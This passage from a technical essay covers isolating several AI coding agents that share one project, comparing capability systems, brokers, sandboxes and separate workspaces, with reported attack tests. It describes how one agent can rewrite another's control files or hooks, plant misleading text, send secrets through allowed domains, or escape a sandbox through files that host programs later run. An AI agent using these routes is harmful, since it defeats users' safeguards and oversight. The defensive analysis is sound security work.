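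The agents run in the same host but don't follow shared security rules. Microsoft notes that they don't use a common format for hooks. Its *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns users not to assume that a setting for one agent protects another. The company's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists trust boundaries around workspaces, extension publishers, tool servers and network destinations, but none between two agents in the same workspace.

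Microsoft does enforce one rule across agents from different makers. Claude and Codex can't apply the controls an organisation sets for Copilot, so VS Code disables both agents wherever those controls are in force, unless an administrator makes an exception. With an exception, the agents run without following the controls. Disabling them by default is reasonable for security, though it also favours Microsoft's own product. The rule covers only agents inside VS Code, so a developer can still open a terminal outside the editor and run Claude Code or Codex in the same folder.

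### Where the comparison breaks down

Browser makers could require separation because extensions can't run without a browser. When Google or Mozilla changed the rules, developers had to adapt their extensions or lose their users. No company has that kind of control over coding agents on an ordinary computer, where an agent is one more program the user can install. The operating system's maker comes closest, and Google used that position on Android to give every app its own identity. An editor's maker has less control, because a rival agent can run outside the editor and still work on the same files.

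However, having a platform owner isn't enough to keep extensions separate. Microsoft could have separated VS Code's extensions from each other but hasn't. Mozilla offered a safer development kit for years, but most popular extensions didn't use it, and Mozilla later replaced the old model largely for engineering reasons. An owner also has to accept the drawbacks, which for an editor could mean losing extensions that developers rely on every day.

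Extensions and agents also differ in what they need to share. Chrome could isolate extensions' variables and they could still do their work, but agents have to edit the same project. Extensions do need to edit the same web pages, so Chrome left those shared. The risk is smaller there because an extension's changes to a page normally disappear when the user reloads it, while an edited control file stays in place. Chrome also takes an extension's permissions from a file packaged with the extension, not from the page it is working on. Agents could similarly keep more of their control files outside the project, but teams would then need another way to share them.

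## Would capabilities remove the problem?

One agent can reach another's control files because both have the ambient authority of the user's account. In a capability system, a program starts with no access. It can use an object only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable reference that identifies the object and permits a particular use of it.

### References instead of names

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Levy's book on capability-based computers, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Each computation in their design had a list of capabilities. An entry pointed to an object, such as a block of stored data, and stated whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it. The computation referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could use only what the list contained.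 (Linux uses the same word for a set of administrator powers, which are something else.)

Most operating systems use access lists instead. An access list belongs to a file and records who may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities behave differently once programs start running, although they seem to hold the same information in an access matrix, where an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. With access lists, a program names a file and the system looks up the permission separately. With capabilities, a program can't refer to a file without also having permission to use it.

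This difference would have prevented the accident in Hardy's compiler story. The user would have had to give the compiler a reference that allowed it to write the debugging output, and the user had no reference that allowed writing to the billing file. Miller and colleagues add that the compiler would still have to keep track of what each reference was for. A program that tries every reference it holds until one works can still become a confused deputy.

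Access lists and capability systems also differ in what they treat as a separate party. Someone has to keep the names in an access list up to date, so in practice the names are user accounts, which seldom change. Capability systems instead give each running program its own list of what it can access, so two agents under one account, or even two copies of the same agent, can have different access.

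A program can pass a capability on, but only to a program it already has a reference to. If no chain of references connects two programs, neither can give the other access to anything. An owner who may want to withdraw access later can hand out a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes requests on to the file. When the owner disables the forwarder, the reference stops working for the recipient and for anyone the recipient passed it to. Miller and colleagues trace this method to 1974 and cite it against the common belief that nobody can revoke capabilities.

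### What agents A, B and C would hold

Suppose the developer in the earlier example starts each agent with only the references its work requires:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source folder | read, write | read, write | read |
| Build output | no reference | no reference | read, write |
| Its own control files | read | read | read |
| The other agents' control files | no reference | no reference | no reference |
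| Saved credentials | no reference | no reference | no reference |
| Internet | no reference | documentation sites | build servers |

A cannot edit B's control files because it has no way to refer to them, so no rule is needed to forbid it. W(A) is now the set of files for which A holds a write reference. All nine conditions for the three agents hold as long as no write reference covers a control file.

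The advantage grows when the developer installs another agent, D. The older agents have no access to D's files unless somebody grants it, so no deny-list needs updating.

However, a reference to a folder normally covers everything inside it. If the developer gives A the project's main folder, A also gets every control file stored there. To prevent this, the developer would have to grant separate subfolders, or the makers would have to keep control files somewhere else. The protection therefore depends on how people arrange their projects as well as on the operating system.

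Capabilities also don't stop agents from influencing each other through text. A can write a misleading comment in a source file, and B's model may follow it when B reads the file. Most capability systems keep references separate from ordinary data, so the comment can't give B any new access. But B can still misuse the access it already has, for instance by sending project files to one of its permitted sites.

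### Capsicum and Landlock

Ordinary operating systems already have something close to a capability. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. The program can keep using the descriptor without looking up the file's name again and can pass it to another program. Descriptors alone don't confine an agent, though, because the agent can still open other files by name.

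*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) adds a capability mode to the Unix system FreeBSD. A program that chooses to enter this mode can't look up files by their full path or reach other shared lists of names, such as the list of running programs. It can use only the descriptors it already holds or receives later. Each descriptor can be limited to some of about 60 rights, and a descriptor for a folder gives access only to what is inside it. Neither the program nor anything it starts can leave capability mode.

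The researchers developed Capsicum because neither file permissions nor administrator-set rules were designed for one application handling many kinds of material for one user. Their example was a web browser, but the description also fits a coding agent. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, needed about 100 lines of changes to use Capsicum's sandbox, and a network-monitoring tool needed about ten.

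A coding agent would probably be harder to adapt. It constantly starts compilers, test programs and package managers, which look up files by name. Even starting a program on Unix normally involves looking up files by path, so Watson and colleagues had to provide a special library for starting programs. An agent's maker could rewrite the agent, but not every tool a project might use.

Linux has a partial form of capabilities, called Landlock, that lets programs keep using names. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a program can restrict itself without administrator rights. The program lists the kinds of action to control, then grants itself some of them in particular folders. Linux denies all other uses of the listed actions. The program can add restrictions later but can't remove any, and every program it starts inherits them. An agent could therefore confine itself and its unmodified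 build tools before reading anything untrusted.

Landlock takes away some of the authority a program gets from its account, whereas a program in a pure capability system starts with none. Actions that the program leaves off its list stay under the ordinary permissions, and Landlock can't yet control some actions, such as changing a file's owner. It also can't make exceptions for individual files inside a folder it has opened for writing. A developer who lets A write to the main project folder would therefore face the same problem as with a capability for that folder.

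### A cell for each agent

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes Zero-Trust Agent Cells, a system designed for coding agents. The paper assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, including its model and any code it writes. The system runs each agent in a cell, a strict sandbox where the agent can't read the contents of project files, use the network or start programs. The agent can only send requests to a broker, a trusted program that carries out the permitted ones.

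The broker handles a request in six stages:

1. It checks a digital signature to confirm which cell sent the request. Other programs under the same account can also contact the broker, so without this check one agent could pose as another.
2. It works out which file, program or network address the request would actually affect.
3. It compares that object with its policy, which allows the request, refuses it or requires a person's approval.
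4. If approval is necessary, it holds the request for a reviewer.
5. It carries out the request, checking when it opens a file for reading that this is still the file it authorised.
6. It records the result in a signed log.

The second and fifth stages explain the paper's title. A file name can lead to a different file from the one it appears to describe, and a moment later it can lead to another. Many agents check the name but leave another program to find the file. Commey attributes many of the weaknesses disclosed in 2025 and 2026 to this gap. Anthropic similarly concluded that when users share folders with its office agent, Claude Cowork, the software has to follow any links in a path before it decides whether to permit access.

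Approvals follow the same principle. The reviewer sees the file the request would actually affect, and the approval covers only that cell, that request and that object. It can be used only once and expires after ten minutes. If the agent changes what the name refers to after the reviewer approves, the approval no longer applies.

The broker can also run programs, such as Python, for the agent. It runs each one in a sandbox built from the same policy, where the program cannot access the network or start other programs. Any action that would need approval if the agent requested it directly fails in the sandbox, because a running program cannot request approval.

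The system borrows from capability thinking by removing the agent's ambient authority and giving it a single controlled channel. An approval is the part most like a capability, since it permits one use of one object, although the agent can't pass it on. But agents still request files by path, and the broker compares each path with a list of rules, 26 in the default policy. The broker applies the first rule that matches and allows any path in the workspace that matches none. Inside the workspace, the policy is therefore a deny-list that someone has to keep up to date. Commey acknowledges that the rules for handoffs, where another program later loads or runs what an agent wrote, cover only the programs the author knew about.

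### What the tests found

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks from one cell, A, with a second agent's cell, B, as a possible victim. After each attack, the test program checked what had happened, for instance whether a marked secret had left the machine. With no defences, all 74 attacks succeeded. Commey then ran the same attacks against the full system and two simpler designs. The first had an allow-list of tools, and the second added a sandbox for commands, modelled on those in current products.

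| Type of attack | Attacks | Allow-list: lost | Allow-list and sandbox: lost | Full system: lost | Full system: held for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handoffs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Going around the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
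| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The full system blocked the remaining 58 attacks outright. The comparison somewhat favours it, because 11 of the attacks target requests and approvals, which the simpler designs don't check. The difference remains large without those 11. The simpler designs lost to 55 and 45 of the other 63 attacks, while the full system still lost to two.

The handoffs are the most relevant cases for agents that share a project. All eight got past both simpler designs, because the sandbox covered the commands the agent ran but not the programs that used the files afterwards. The full system blocked three and held five for review. One of the five was an attempt to change another agent's hooks. That test checked only whether the harmful content reached the file, and didn't run the second agent.

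Commey also tested the broker without the cell around the agent. All ten attempts to bypass the broker succeeded, although it still handled the other attacks as well as before. Adding a broker to an existing agent without confining the agent would give much less protection, because the agent could bypass the broker.

Other tests removed one defence at a time. Removing the approval step had the largest effect, letting 18 more attacks succeed, so the result of the main test depends partly on the human reviewer. In that test, 14 attacks counted as held because the reviewer never responded. If a tired reviewer had approved all 14, as many as 16 of the 74 attacks could have succeeded, which is still far fewer than 56 but eight times the headline figure of 2.

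The stronger protection also stopped some legitimate work. Forty-three of 46 ordinary operations succeeded, with eight approval prompts. Only four of seven complete workflows (such as changing a feature, testing it and recording the change) succeeded. Both simpler designs completed everything without prompts. The stronger protection prompted about once every six operations, while Zhao measured ordinary approval prompts on roughly half of tool calls, though the tasks were different.

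The failed workflows needed to start one program from another, use a separate Python environment, or use a shortcut for recording changes. The first restriction is serious because build tools routinely start other programs, so larger projects would probably run into it often. Speed is less of a concern, since the broker added about 4 milliseconds to a request and Python took 26 milliseconds to start instead of 8.

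### How far the results apply

One person designed the system, the attacks and the simplified versions of its competitors. The tests used one small Python project and scripted requests instead of a real agent. Before anyone could repeat the test with a commercial agent, its maker would have to replace its tools with calls to the broker.

The system also runs only on macOS. Its policy has to protect particular files inside a writable workspace, which Landlock can't do, so a Linux version would need another mechanism.

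More importantly for shared projects, cells A and B had separate workspaces. By a count of the published list, only five attacks directly involved B's cell, and the full system blocked all five. This is encouraging evidence that one agent can't read another's private files or impersonate it. But it is weak evidence about two agents that must edit the same source code, where the path rules matter most.

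While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the system. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the problem the system was meant to solve. Commey fixed all eight, but extending the tests kept turning up new cases, so there may well be others. The trusted part has only about 3,200 lines of code, not counting libraries, so a thorough review is practical.

Anthropic describes a similar pattern in its own products, where widely used virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes held up and custom components failed. A broker for coding agents is also a custom component. Installing one adds a program that can reach everything the agents can, and a mistake in that program could affect every agent.

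### What an allowed domain grants

The two attacks that got past the full system both sent a secret to a network address that the policy allowed. A broker can control where data may go, but it can't detect every way an agent might disguise a secret. Commey lists this as outside the system's guarantees.

Anthropic had a related problem in Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved domains. One approved domain was Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that an attacker could use that domain to send a user's files to a different Anthropic account. The allow-list worked as designed, since the domain was on it.

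Anthropic concluded that an allowed domain "may be better conceptualized as a capability grant". Approving a domain permits everything that anyone can do there, which may include uploading files, publishing software or posting messages. The fix is a proxy in the virtual machine that rejects requests to Anthropic's domain unless they carry that session's own token. This narrows the grant from any use of the service to that session's use, much as a capability covers one use of an object instead of everything it can do.

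Agent C in the example has access only to build servers. If those servers also let users publish packages, C can publish packages too, unless the grant excludes publishing. Someone who writes a network rule needs to know what each service can do as well as its address.

As an alternative for protecting secrets, Commey suggests never giving one cell both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The system doesn't yet have separate network rules for each cell, though separate brokers could provide them. Even that might not be enough when agents share a project. If agent A can read a secret and write source files, and agent B can read those files and use the network, together they can send the secret out even though neither could do so alone.

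### Agents that create other agents

So far the developer has started every agent. But many agents now create subagents for parts of a task and end them when the work is done. Traditional access control suits people and long-lived services, which administrators can register in advance. Cai, Zhang and Hei argue in *When Child Inherits* (2026) that agent frameworks have no formal model for deciding what each new agent may do. None of the three open-source frameworks they examined restricted a subagent's tools to those its role required.

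In their own model, the agents form a tree with one main agent at the top. Each agent has a role, and each role has a list of permitted tools and services. They propose a central registry that records an agent's permissions when its parent creates it. The permissions can't change afterwards, and a parent can't grant anything it lacks. If G(i) is everything agent i may use, then

G(child) ⊆ G(parent),

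where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Permissions can stay the same or shrink at each step down the tree, so no subagent can have more access than the main agent, however many generations there are.

Fixed permissions prevent an agent from gradually gaining more access through persuasion. But they make the system less flexible, because an agent that needs another file would presumably have to hand the work to a new agent with a broader role. The registry also differs from a true capability system because it checks each action against a central table of permissions instead of relying on references that agents hold. Cai and colleagues support the design mainly with a formal argument.

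Their rule doesn't extend easily to agents from different makers. A and B have no common parent except the developer, who starts them separately, and neither maker can require the other to use its registry. An editor that hosts several agents could keep one registry for all of them, but that registry wouldn't cover agents that run outside the editor. The model also leaves part of the memory problem unsolved. Cai and colleagues would give a subagent only the sections of its parent's memory that suit its role, but they leave accurate labeling of those sections to future work.

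Anthropic uses part of this approach in Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and each session gets its own token, which has narrower access and can be revoked without affecting the user's login. The company still regards it as an open question whether agents should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions.

### Who would choose the grants?

Capabilities may only replace one configuration problem with another, because somebody still has to decide what each agent receives. The decision can be easy when a user points to a file and asks for a change, since pointing to the file can also grant access to it. But coding requests are often less specific. When a developer asks an agent to find out why logins fail, neither of them can specify at the start which files the task will require.

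If the grants are too narrow, the agent must keep asking for more, and users who approve 93% of prompts may approve those too. If they are too broad, the agent again gets the whole project folder and every control file in it. A reasonable compromise would be to grant access to the source and test folders at the start and prompt the user for anything else. Most requests would then need no prompt, and a request for a control file would stand out more.

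Even with this difficulty, grants are simpler to choose than deny-list rules. For five agents, the developer needs five sets of grants, each based on what that agent is supposed to do. A complete deny-list has to cover 25 combinations of what one agent writes and another loads.

Another objection is that some tasks require one agent to edit another's instructions. A developer may change the project's test procedure and ask A to update the instructions for every agent. Zarzycki's figures suggest that such edits are too common to ban outright.

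Capabilities can handle this better than a fixed rule. The developer could give A a write reference to B's instruction file through a forwarder, then disable the forwarder when the task ends. Until then, the influence graph would have an arrow from A to B, but only because the developer chose to create it. The reference would cover only that file, so it wouldn't let A change B's settings or hooks.

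The developer would still have to judge the new text, because permission to edit a file doesn't make the edit safe. An approval like Commey's could cover the exact content A wants to write, so that A can't substitute something else after the review.

Source code is harder to separate. If A edits a test and C runs it, A's code runs with C's permissions, even if A has never had access to C's control files. Commey treats such handoffs as something no path rule can control and leaves them to human reviewers. Capabilities can still limit the damage by giving C's test runs only what the tests need, such as the source files and a temporary folder, with no credentials or network access.

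## What does isolating the whole workspace achieve?

Workspace-wide isolation puts one boundary around the working environment, so a developer can set it up without changing the agents or knowing which files each one loads. The term covers two designs that protect different things. In a shared box, all the agents work on the same project folder inside one container or virtual machine. With separate boxes, each agent has its own copy of the project, and its changes reach the main copy only after review.

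### A shared box and separate boxes

Suppose the developer moves agents A, B and C into one container that holds the project and the agents' settings, but not the rest of the home directory. None of them can then read the developer's saved credentials or change another project. This limit holds however the agents influence each other. If R is everything that programs in the box can reach, then each agent's direct access D(i) lies inside R, so its effective authority does too:

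E(i) ⊆ R.

The developer can rely on this without drawing the influence graph, provided that nothing outside the box acts on what the agents write.

Inside the box, the agents can still change each other's control files, so all six arrows in the graph remain. A shared box can also remove an existing separation. B needs the internet, so the box has to allow it. If the developer then turns off the agents' own sandboxes because the box seems sufficient, A gains internet access too.

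With separate boxes, A can write only to its own copy of the project, while B loads its control files from a different copy. None of the six arrows exists while the agents are working. An arrow can return at the merge. If the developer accepts A's change to one of B's control files, B will load it with its next copy of the project. But the developer now has three merges to check, one for each agent, instead of six pairs of agents. With ten agents, there would be ten merges instead of 90 pairs.

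| | No box | Shared box | Separate boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads credentials in the developer's home directory | possible | blocked | blocked |
| A changes B's personal control files | possible | possible if they are in the box | blocked |
| A changes B's control files in the project | possible | possible | only through a reviewed merge |
| A uses B's internet access | possible | possible, within the box's network rules | only through a reviewed merge |
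| C runs code that A wrote | possible | possible | only through a reviewed merge |

The last column assumes that the boxes have no other connection. A local service or a download cache that all three agents can write to could connect them again.

### Containers, virtual machines and remote computers

Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a lighter version called a microVM, which runs a stripped-down Linux kernel that gives an attacker less to exploit. Pillar Security, the company behind the sandbox research by Cohen and colleagues, considers microVMs the strongest option and says that containers aren't security boundaries, but Anthropic counts established container software among the components that have held up in its products.

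The choice between a container and a virtual machine matters less for protecting agents from each other, because a shared writable folder connects them either way. An ordinary container with its own copy of the project would protect B better than a virtual machine that shares the live copy.

A separate clone gives an agent its own project files and version-control data. Many developers instead use worktrees, which are extra working folders connected to one repository. Worktrees stop agents from overwriting each other's files, though DZone points out that two agents can still make conflicting changes on different branches. Worktrees are not a security boundary, because agents under one account can open each other's worktrees and all the worktrees depend on the same repository data. Docker's documentation likewise describes a feature that has an agent work on its own branch as "a workflow convenience,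 not a security boundary", because the agent still has access to the full repository.

The box can also be on another computer. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages and has no access to the developer's machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes hosted microVMs that developers control with the same commands as local ones. A remote box keeps agents away from the developer's home directory and local services, but the developer still has to bring the finished work back.

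Some sandboxes contain only part of an agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover file tools, hooks or MCP servers, which run directly on the host. All but one of the company's other isolation options put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) in a separate Linux sandbox. The developer chooses which folders and network addresses the sandbox can reach, so the same tool could give three agents one shared folder or a folder each.

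### What Claude Cowork's virtual machine contains

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office work, where users are less likely to be able to judge a technical approval prompt. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine that had access to the workspace folder the user had chosen and the folder with Claude's settings, but no other files on the host. Users can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate from outside its kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

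Anthropic has since moved two parts of the product out of the virtual machine, including the agent's main loop. It moved the loop because any failure during the machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since code that the agent runs is still inside. However, the original design had no outside program that could grant the agent an exception. Now that the loop runs outside, whether it can grant exceptions depends on how Anthropic writes it.

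The other part is local MCP servers. Some of them have to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases, and others broke when the virtual machine was updated. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. Each server runs outside the virtual machine and can receive requests from the agent, so allowing one partly undoes the isolation.

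Cowork's virtual machine protects the host from one agent. If the user opened the same folder in another maker's coding agent, the virtual machine wouldn't protect the first agent from the second, because both would be working on the same live files.

### Development containers

A development container holds a project's compilers and other tools, and often the agent too. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex that includes a firewall with an allow-list. Anthropic has one for Claude Code, intended to let the agent run unattended without asking for approval at each step.

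OpenAI warns that these containers don't prevent every attack. If a developer turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI advises using this arrangement only with trusted repositories. A developer with several agents has another reason to keep the inner sandboxes on, because they may be all that separates the agents from each other. Keeping them on isn't always possible, since some containers block the system features that the inner sandbox needs.

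Rebuilding the container doesn't necessarily undo a harmful change. OpenAI's example keeps Codex's configuration in storage that outlasts the container so that users don't have to set it up again, but a bad setting would persist too. The files that describe the container normally sit in the project as well. They are also control files, so an agent inside the container shouldn't be able to change them without review.

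### Terok gives every task its own repository

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, describe an open-source system from a German research centre that uses separate boxes. They first expected a container to be enough, but soon found other problems that it didn't solve. Terok now has four safeguards:

- Each task runs in its own container, or in a microVM as an experimental option.
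- A firewall controls outgoing connections and asks the user about new ones.
- A vault outside the container holds the credentials.
- A separate repository, called a gateway, receives the agent's work.

The gateway separates the agents from each other. When Terok starts a task, it copies the project's main repository into a new gateway, and the agent can read and write only that copy. The user decides which changes to forward to the main repository and when to bring other people's changes into the gateway.

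If A, B and C each had its own Terok task, A's edit to one of B's control files would stay in A's gateway until the developer forwarded it. Terok can run agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Copilot unmodified, so unlike a broker or a shared registry of permissions, it doesn't need their makers to cooperate.

Vyskočil and colleagues admit that reviewing the gateway is a burden and that a covert change could be hard to spot. They argue that users can at least check the result in larger portions instead of approving every step. Their threat model excludes escapes from the container or microVM, and they report no attack tests, so the case for Terok rests on its design.

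### Aegis OS tests separate copies

Zhao designed Aegis OS for developers who run agents from different makers in parallel, and reports tests of it. Each agent works in a private copy of the project without approval prompts. When it finishes, it asks to merge its changes. A person either approves that merge or approves merges in advance for a limited time.

For each changed file, Aegis OS compares the version the agent started with, the agent's version and the current version in the main project. If two agents change different lines, it combines their work. If they make incompatible changes to the same lines, it rejects the whole merge and leaves the project as it was. In one test, three agents edited the same file. Only the last agent's work survived when they wrote directly to a shared folder, but Aegis OS kept all three sets of changes.

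Aegis OS also caught all ten conflicts on the same line, and all ten cases where changes to different lines would together have broken the program. It caught the latter by running the compiler before accepting the merge. These checks detect changes that don't fit together, but they would pass a harmful change that compiles.

Zhao also ran 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories, and compared Aegis OS with a sandbox modelled on those in Claude Code and Codex:

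| | Successful attacks, all 80 | Successful attacks without the 20 conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in the live folder, network on | 68 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Sandbox in the live folder, network off | 48 (60%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Aegis OS | 0 | 0 |

The last column leaves out two categories that test conflicting edits by agents, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't try to handle. The difference remains large without them. But Zhao wrote the attacks to match the system's components, and says the results don't rule out methods that the tests didn't include. A zero can also be misleading, since an early Linux version passed two categories only because a mistake hid the workspace from the sandbox. Zhao fixed the mistake and reported it.

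For several agents in one project, the most relevant category is changes to files that other programs run automatically. Even when a user has approved merges in advance, Aegis OS prompts a person about any change to a file on its list of sensitive files. This check stopped all ten attempts in the category, and all ten succeeded when Zhao switched it off. However, the list is a deny-list, so it protects only the files on it, and a developer who approves merges in advance would have to make sure that it covers the control files of every agent in use.

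For Aegis OS to keep agents separate, the developer has to block or redirect each agent's built-in tools, because an agent that uses them can bypass the private copy. Even then, Aegis OS lets agents in the same organisation message each other without approval, so A can still influence B through text before any merge, although it can't directly access B's files that way.

### Comparisons between products

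Independent comparisons of these products are only starting to appear. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a November comparison for Kudelski Security, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. According to Vyskočil and colleagues, nono relies on operating-system limits for its boundary, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs, and OpenShell can use either a container or a microVM.

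TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a September test of four sandboxes against six kinds of attack. All were better than no sandbox, but none blocked everything. Two were TNG's own, which gives some credibility to the finding that they were incomplete.

### What comes back out of the box

An agent's work is useful only if it leaves the isolated environment, and the programs that then use it often have more authority than the agent. The seven findings that Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026 cover Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In nearly every case, the agent stayed within its sandbox and only wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

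The researchers describe four kinds of failure: deny-lists that couldn't cover everything in a complex operating system, project configuration that other programs run as code, rules that approved commands by name alone, and powerful local services outside the sandbox.

The influence graph can also include these outside programs. Let H be a program on the host, such as the developer's code editor. If A can write something that H loads, there is an arrow from A to H. A's effective authority then includes D(H), which may be everything the user's account can do. The limit E(i) ⊆ R no longer holds, even though the box works as designed.

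Of the five findings that makers have fixed, three affected only Cursor and one affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The fifth was in Codex, and OpenAI paid a reward for it as a high-severity bug. Google lowered the severity rating of the two findings in Antigravity because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch them. According to the article, Pillar Security replied that trusting such a repository is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce.

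Google's reasoning is fair for a developer who works only on familiar code with one agent. It is less convincing when several agents share a project, because the user has usually trusted the repository long ago. An attacker would then need to mislead only one agent, perhaps through a web page or a bug report, and that agent could change the files the others use. The attacker still has to get past a model, which may not be easy, but no longer has to persuade the user to trust the project.

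One remedy is to run more of the outside programs in the box too. A development container can hold the compiler and the tests, and Zhao recommends running builds inside the Aegis OS sandbox. Another is to check files before anything on the host uses them. Docker's documentation advises reviewing files that run code automatically after every agent session, before saving changes to the project's history, building the project or opening it in an editor. With a live shared folder, that review may come too late, because an editor that is already open may load a changed file first. A separate copy avoids this because host programs don't normally use the agent's files until after the merge.

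Even after a reviewed merge, A's source code runs with the developer's permissions if the developer runs the program on the host. Zhao names this as a remaining risk. The same kind of handoff got past the simpler sandboxes in Commey's tests.

### How many developers use a box?

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 38.2% were using an isolation environment, 10.3% had stopped using one, and 51.5% had never used one. A third of them worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the real rate of use to be considerably lower. But seven of the 35 who had never used one said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some of them had some protection.

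Among people who had never used one, the most common reason was that they hadn't considered it (60%). About a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set everything up again, eight about networking, seven about sharing files with the host, and only four about slowness.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Claude Code on Macs, to remove some of these obstacles. It scored 19 out of 23 on Prasakis's own test of usability features, the same as Docker Sandboxes, while three other products scored 12. The test did not measure resistance to attack.

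The two highest-scoring products both give the sandbox access to the live project folder automatically. Prasakis accepts that the agent can then read, change or destroy anything in it. Automatic access addresses the complaint about file sharing, but it means that separate microVMs opened on one project would not isolate the agents from each other. A product could make private copies of the folder just as convenient, though users would still have to review the merges.

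Organisations are also still deciding what to adopt. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes the university's use of the product as an ongoing experiment, not an agreed standard.

### What isolation costs

Copying a project takes little time. Zhao measured how long several methods took with 1,000 files totalling 78 MB:

| Method | Mac | Linux (btrfs file system) |
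|---|---|---|
| Aegis OS copy | 6.3 ms | 15.6 ms |
| Ordinary copy | 205 ms | 9.9 ms |
| New worktree | 125 ms | 57 ms |
| Local clone | 382 ms | 69 ms |

Even the slowest took less than half a second. Aegis OS can also share unchanged data between copies, so ten agents on a Mac used 19.5 MB in one test instead of 781 MB. But it leaves out large folders such as installed packages and build results, so an agent may have to download or rebuild them. Virtual machines take extra time to start a second operating system. Pillar Security also lists higher memory use and limits on session length among the drawbacks of microVMs.

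In Zhao's test of 50 tasks with 30 steps each, asking before every change produced 860 prompts, while Aegis OS produced 50, one for each merge. Assuming five seconds per prompt in both cases, Zhao estimates that this cuts approval time from 72 minutes to about four. Reviewing merges probably takes much longer, because five seconds may be enough to judge a single command but not all the changes from a 30-step task. If each merge took five minutes to read, the total would be 250 minutes. Teams that already review all their code would spend much of this time anyway, but they would have to look for changes to control files as well as ordinary bugs. A merge tool could help by listing those changes separately.

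Isolation can also hide an agent from the company's security team. Many companies install monitoring software on staff computers to detect suspicious programs, but Anthropic's customers found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. On Linux, a monitor in the host's kernel can still observe programs in a container, because they share that kernel. On a Mac, common container products run Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so a monitor on the host again can't observe the programs inside.

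Finally, isolating the workspace doesn't protect the credentials a developer puts inside it. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that an agent with too many permissions still holds every key it received. Terok, SideKernel and Aegis OS address this by keeping the real credentials outside the workspace and adding them to the agent's requests as they leave. The agent can then use a key but can't read or copy it.

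This doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to contact. Aegis OS can limit a key to particular actions and parts of a website, but Zhao notes that an agent with permission to post bug reports could still put private source code in one. Separate boxes help because each agent can have its own keys and network rules. In the example, B's box could have access to documentation sites and C's to the build servers, while A's would need to connect only to its model. In a shared box, all three agents could use whatever any one of them needed, unless their own sandboxes restricted their access.

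## What should a threat model for a shared environment include?

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who or what could harm it, how, and which risks its designers have chosen to leave out. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from security tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025. For one product, an assistant that resolves bug reports, the researchers listed two possible attackers, one who can only read the code and post reports and one who can also change the code. They also listed two targets, the repositories and the computers that run the assistant.

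The other product let users build and publish their own agents. The researchers left users who deliberately build harmful agents out of its threat model, because such an agent wouldn't reveal a flaw in the platform.

Each of these models covers one product with one development team. A model for a shared environment also has to cover what the agents can do to each other. It has to specify who will deal with each risk, because no single team is in charge.

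### A threat model for agents A, B and C

The table below uses the earlier example, with agent C running in the build system on the developer's own machine. "Developer" means the person who runs the agents. In a company, an administrator could fill that role in many of the rows.

| Part of the model | Design question | Defence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: agents A, B and C | Which files can each agent write that a peer loads? | Separate write access, or separate copies of the project | Developer |
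| Principal: the user | Which decisions need a person, and can that person see their real effect? | Few prompts, each showing the actual file and the new text | Maker of the agent that asks |
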